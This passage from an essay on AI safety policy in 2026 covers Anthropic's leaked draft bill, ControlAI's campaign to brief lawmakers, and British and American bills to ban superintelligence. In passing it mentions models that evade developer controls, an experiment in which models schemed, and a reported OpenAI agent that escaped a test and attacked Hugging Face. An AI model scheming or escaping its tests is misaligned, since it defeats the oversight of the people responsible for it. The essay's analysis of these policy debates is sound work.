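A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress lends more support to the charge of capture. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

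Sacks complained that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, while safety advocates thought it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. Both complaints could be right, because a law could require paperwork from hundreds of companies and still make it almost impossible to stop the largest ones, which would benefit greatly from that combination.

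Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's published framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because some of Amodei's ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that even a partial draft can become legislators' starting template. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

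Six weeks later Amodei's proposals were stricter on several of the disputed points. Under them, the government could block a training run without showing an imminent danger, outside testers would need a licence, and federal law would be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could go further. The backlash may have caused some of these changes, though Cimino's reply suggests Anthropic was already working on the newer ideas.

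The draft also shows why governments need their own experts. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology examined OpenAI's plan for regulating the most advanced AI. Its *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan specified how state laws would be overridden far more fully than it specified the measurement methods, the thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. Policymakers would have to work out most of those details. If they have no specialists to do this, they will probably borrow the details from the companies.

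### Influence from inside the companies

AI safety researchers disagree about whether working for AI companies helps. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government for a way to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signers are hard to call uninformed, and many would presumably lose money if their employers slowed down.

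Amodei gives the fullest defence of working inside a company. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz finds the recruitment effect plausible but thinks the practices at the "top" are still badly inadequate, in which case they don't justify the extra speed.

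On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, released a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

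Neither the employees nor the critics trust commercial competition to set a safe pace, and someone could consistently have signed both documents. They disagree about whether a safety researcher should lend a company credibility in the meantime. The signature counts don't show which side is right, or how common either view is among safety researchers.

The strongest practical argument for staying close to the companies has been that it gives the field access to policymakers in Washington. This has led to meetings, an accord and access to models, but no federal safety law. VandeHei and Allen noted in December that none had passed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's September essay. States have done more. California passed SB 53, a law on frontier AI, in 2025, and New York followed with a similar bill. Amodei wants to strengthen both.

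The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects any such bill will have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

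## What have campaigns aimed at legislators achieved?

Campaign groups have also asked legislators to take a public position on AI. The best-documented of these groups is ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence. It began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts in Parliament, and has since started similar work in Canada, Germany and the United States.

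### How ControlAI recruits lawmakers

García Martínez, one of ControlAI's advisers, describes the group's method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). The group first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so it began writing to others as well. The advisers kept following up with those who didn't reply. Politicians who agreed to meet got a 45-minute briefing, usually from two ControlAI staff. Most of the politicians knew AI only from using ChatGPT for simple tasks, and an MP's three to five staff rarely had time to learn more.

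The advisers start with the May 2023 one-sentence statement on extinction and its signers. García Martínez explains that a campaigner who says AI could cause extinction has to prove it immediately, whereas a politician who sees the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of AI companies wants to know why these people are worried. The advisers explain that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They describe an experiment in which models schemed, and compare AI with bridges and medicines, which must meet safety standards before anyone uses them. They also bring polls and press cuttings to show that voters care. Finally, they ask the politician to sign a statement and to suggest colleagues who might be interested.

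The statement is milder than ControlAI's own position and doesn't mention a ban. It reports that Nobel prize winners, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It says that specialised AI is useful but that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and calls on Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made this promise in its manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was partly asking ministers to keep it.

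According to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement by February 2026, although the MPs and staff who saw it early on had said that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Warnings about extinction ranked last when researchers tested short messages on American adults, but a politician in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and raise objections.

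The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit. Once there were 40 or 50, they began introducing colleagues, and more constituents used ControlAI's website to write to their MPs. The advisers then encouraged supporters to speak publicly and to take action in Parliament.

### The British results to May 2026

The most detailed evaluation of ControlAI's campaign, by lgonza and a co-author, appeared on the EA Forum. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings. Of the signers, 93 sat at Westminster, about 46 of them in the Commons (7 per cent of MPs) and the rest in the Lords. The other 32 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three advisers, out of a total staff of 9 to 15, did the parliamentary work.

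About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if this rate applied to all 160 meetings, it would account for about 78 signatures (0.485 × 160), leaving 47 politicians who signed without a meeting or before one. The evaluation attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the others may have followed colleagues who had already signed, which would fit García Martínez's account.

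The rate also applies only to people who agreed to a meeting. A politician who thinks the subject is nonsense will probably ignore the invitation, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of those who refused. In May 2025 only one in three had signed. The advisers may have become more persuasive since then, but introductions from supporters probably also brought them more sympathetic politicians.

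Two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 touched on superintelligence, and one was specifically about an international moratorium. The evaluation credits both to the campaign, which may be too generous. According to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international ban. The same peer recalled first speaking on the subject in the Lords while in their twenties, long before ControlAI existed, so the campaign did not create that peer's interest, though it may have helped bring about the debate.

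### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

The two evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they found. Some of these campaigns are hard to compare with it. Greenpeace's Project Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and the PSC Councillor Pledge, a campaign on Palestine, signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months. Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups built up over 40 years, and the Conservative Environment Network counts MPs who accept a set of broad principles. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of MPs who already agreed with one another and wrote open letters.

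The other three are closer. Zero Hour asked parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge asked MPs to support a referendum on membership of the European Union. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask collected MPs' signatures on a parliamentary motion calling for a climate law. A simple measure of efficiency divides a campaign's signatures by the staff time spent on Parliament:

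signatures per staff-year = signatures ÷ (parliamentary staff × years)

For ControlAI, this gives 125 ÷ (3 × 1.33), or about 31. The evaluation gives only a range of staff numbers for the other campaigns, so their results are ranges too:

| Campaign | Signatures | Duration | Parliamentary staff | Signatures per staff-year | MPs' signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 | 12 |
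| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 | 17–35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 | 17–29 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 | 6–12 |

ControlAI collected signatures quickly, at about 94 a year compared with 45 for Zero Hour. But its efficiency is in the middle of Zero Hour's range, and is lower than that of both Zero Hour and the People's Pledge if only MPs are counted. MPs are a stricter test because they face voters and decide most votes on legislation. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures that September. Counting from September lowers the efficiency figure from 31 to about 25.

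The evaluators reply that ControlAI had a harder task, which is fair. Parliament had already passed a climate law before Zero Hour began, and 61 per cent of the public wanted a referendum before the People's Pledge began, whereas hardly any politicians had heard of superintelligence. However, the evaluators also gave ControlAI their highest rating for how much each campaign asked of politicians, which is debatable because its statement mostly repeats other people's warnings and a promise the governing party had already made.

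They also declared a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI commented on their draft and supplied much of the data. They published their comparison openly so that others could criticise it, and they compared ControlAI with well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which was a harder test than comparing it with failures. But they chose the campaigns themselves. They concluded that giving ControlAI more money was likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, though establishing this would require knowing how much a signature reduces that risk.

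The Big Ask shows that the number of signatures is a poor guide to what a campaign achieves. It comes last in the table, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations, at a time when most people already accepted that climate change was a problem.

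### Amendment NC12

The campaign's first attempt to change the law was new clause 12 (NC12), an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped to draft it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the group, proposed it in March 2026. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, including two Conservatives. The clause, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would let ministers shut down a data centre or the AI systems running in it. They could do so only if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that was reasonably likely to cause catastrophic harm, such as widespread disruption of essential services. They would have to explain the decision to Parliament within a week, and companies could appeal to the High Court. Data centres would also have to hold regular emergency drills.

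MPs debated the clause on 16 June. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government give orders to regulated companies when a compromised network threatened national security, and that the government could tell a company to stop using an AI model and isolate it (Hansard (2026)). Sobel asked for a meeting on the matter. The House never voted on the clause, and the bill passed the Commons without it.

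NC12 would probably have lost if MPs had voted on it. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on three other amendments that day. These got between 77 and 162 votes, and the government defeated each with about 250. Even if all of ControlAI's 46 or so MPs had supported NC12, it would have needed about 200 more votes.

Members of the House of Lords called for a similar "kill switch" in early September (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government refused, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it was still available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This objection is reasonable for a model running abroad, but weaker when the danger comes from a data centre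 in Britain.

On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the same bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would give ministers very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. ControlAI's supporters had argued since March that the bill should do more about AI, so they may deserve some credit. But AI-assisted cyberattacks had also become much more common that autumn, which could have led ministers to the same decision.

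### Bills to ban superintelligence

ControlAI later asked for much more than it had in its original statement. On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in Britain. ControlAI wrote the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

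The letter is better evidence of commitment than the 125 signatures, because its signers openly backed a ban that the government opposed. The bill has little chance, because bills introduced through the procedure Sobel used very rarely become law. That procedure gives a backbench MP a few minutes to introduce a bill but no guarantee of a full debate. The second reading was due on 13 November. The government said it would not support a ban but was considering narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

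US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Some offences would carry up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

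A bill in the US Congress lapses if it has not passed when that Congress ends. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Many members of the new Democratic majorities may not want a ban either.

A bill with no chance of passing can still be useful to a campaign. It makes legislators take a position, and a testing requirement may look moderate beside a ban. But such a bill could also help opponents describe all AI safety laws as extreme. Neither bill has been around long enough to tell which effect is stronger.

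### The Senate letter and the Canadian campaign

Other American groups asked for less than a ban. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of both parties in the Senate. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), mainly asks that government set binding safety standards for advanced AI, that independent auditors evaluate the models, and that states remain free to pass stricter laws. The signers described the risks as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", but most of the letter is about companies that break promises and withhold information.

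The letter mentioned existential risk, but its request for ordinary regulation helped to attract a broad coalition. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies signed alongside AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute. Consumer and family groups have members and contacts that a small research field lacks.

In Canada, ControlAI used much the same method as in Britain, with one staff member. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says the work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk. Witnesses included people from ControlAI and from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, which share its concerns. By November 2026, the Canadian campaign had briefed more than 135 lawmakers and had more than 40 public supporters.

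If all of those supporters had been briefed, the Canadian conversion rate would be about 30 per cent, close to Britain's in May 2025. This suggests that the method works outside Britain, at least for gaining supporters. In the United States, ControlAI had met only 18 members of Congress by May 2026, although it had briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices.

### Ministers, lobbyists and election money

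Most of ControlAI's supporters have little direct power over policy. In Britain, ministers control most of Parliament's time and can usually rely on a majority, so an industry that wants to prevent a law has more reason to talk to ministers than to backbenchers. The same evaluation found at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

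In these meetings, ministers at the technology department heard from industry most often. Industry had almost nine times as many meetings as everyone else combined. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind alone had 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups. As the evaluators say, this isn't evidence of improper influence, because ministers are supposed to meet businesses. The comparison with ControlAI is also uneven, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, whose meetings don't appear in the records.

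The imbalance is similar in the United States. García Martínez cites a count by Mass_Driver of 299 federal lobbyists for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon combined in 2024. That is more than five for every AI governance advocate Mass_Driver found, though many of the lobbyists presumably worked on taxes, competition and other subjects.

Companies can also spend on elections, mainly through super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, technology companies and investors planned to put up to $200 million into two new super PACs. García Martínez says they aimed to unseat politicians who did not support AI development enough, a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry had already used.

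The Democrats' victory is weak evidence about whether the money worked, because the super PACs cared more about candidates' views on AI than about their party. A better test would compare the races where they spent heavily with similar races where they did not. Even that would miss politicians who stopped talking about AI to avoid becoming a target. A threat to spend $10 million against anyone who sponsors a safety bill might deter dozens of legislators without the super PAC spending anything.

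### Did the briefings make the difference?

ControlAI clearly caused many of the signatures. According to the evaluation, only one sitting legislator in the world, US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began. Few British politicians would have signed one if nobody had asked them. More than 100 signed before the best-known AI incidents and warnings of summer and autumn 2026, so those events can't explain their support.

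It is much harder to say what made legislators act later. García Martínez acknowledges two outside influences: the growing harm from AI, such as sexualised deepfakes, and the speed of its development. Supporters of the campaign often cite such developments. In the debate on NC12, the Labour MP Melanie Ward pointed to Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found unknown flaws in every major operating system. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, said such dangers should lead to urgent action. The letter to the Senate also cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers as the reason to act.

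Briefings may also help legislators understand later incidents. Berger was surprised by how little attention the news gave to the OpenAI attack. Someone who had never heard of loss of control might have taken it for an ordinary computer fault. If so, briefings may have little visible effect until an incident occurs.

An experiment could separate these effects. ControlAI can't meet every legislator at once, so in a new country it could invite a randomly chosen half of them six months before the rest. Researchers would compare everyone invited first, including those who refused a meeting, with everyone still waiting, as the study of Brazilian mayors did. Incidents and new AI models would affect both groups, so a difference in speeches, votes or sponsorship of bills would probably come from the invitations.

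The effect might be hard to detect. If ControlAI invited 300 legislators, a quarter accepted and half of those signed, it would gain about 37 signatures. If one signer in five then spoke in a debate they would otherwise have ignored, that would add only about seven speakers among the 300. Researchers would probably have to combine results from several countries to detect a difference that small. Supporters would also talk to colleagues who were still waiting for an invitation, which would hide some of the effect by making the invited and not-yet-invited groups more alike.

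ControlAI could make an easier check possible by publishing the dates of its British meetings. Researchers could then see whether the politicians it had briefed spoke about the OpenAI attack more often than others of the same party and seniority who had shown a similar interest in technology. The politicians who accepted a briefing might already have been more worried about AI, so a difference would be weak evidence at most that the briefings had an effect. But if there were no difference, it would be hard to argue that the briefings had prepared them for the news.
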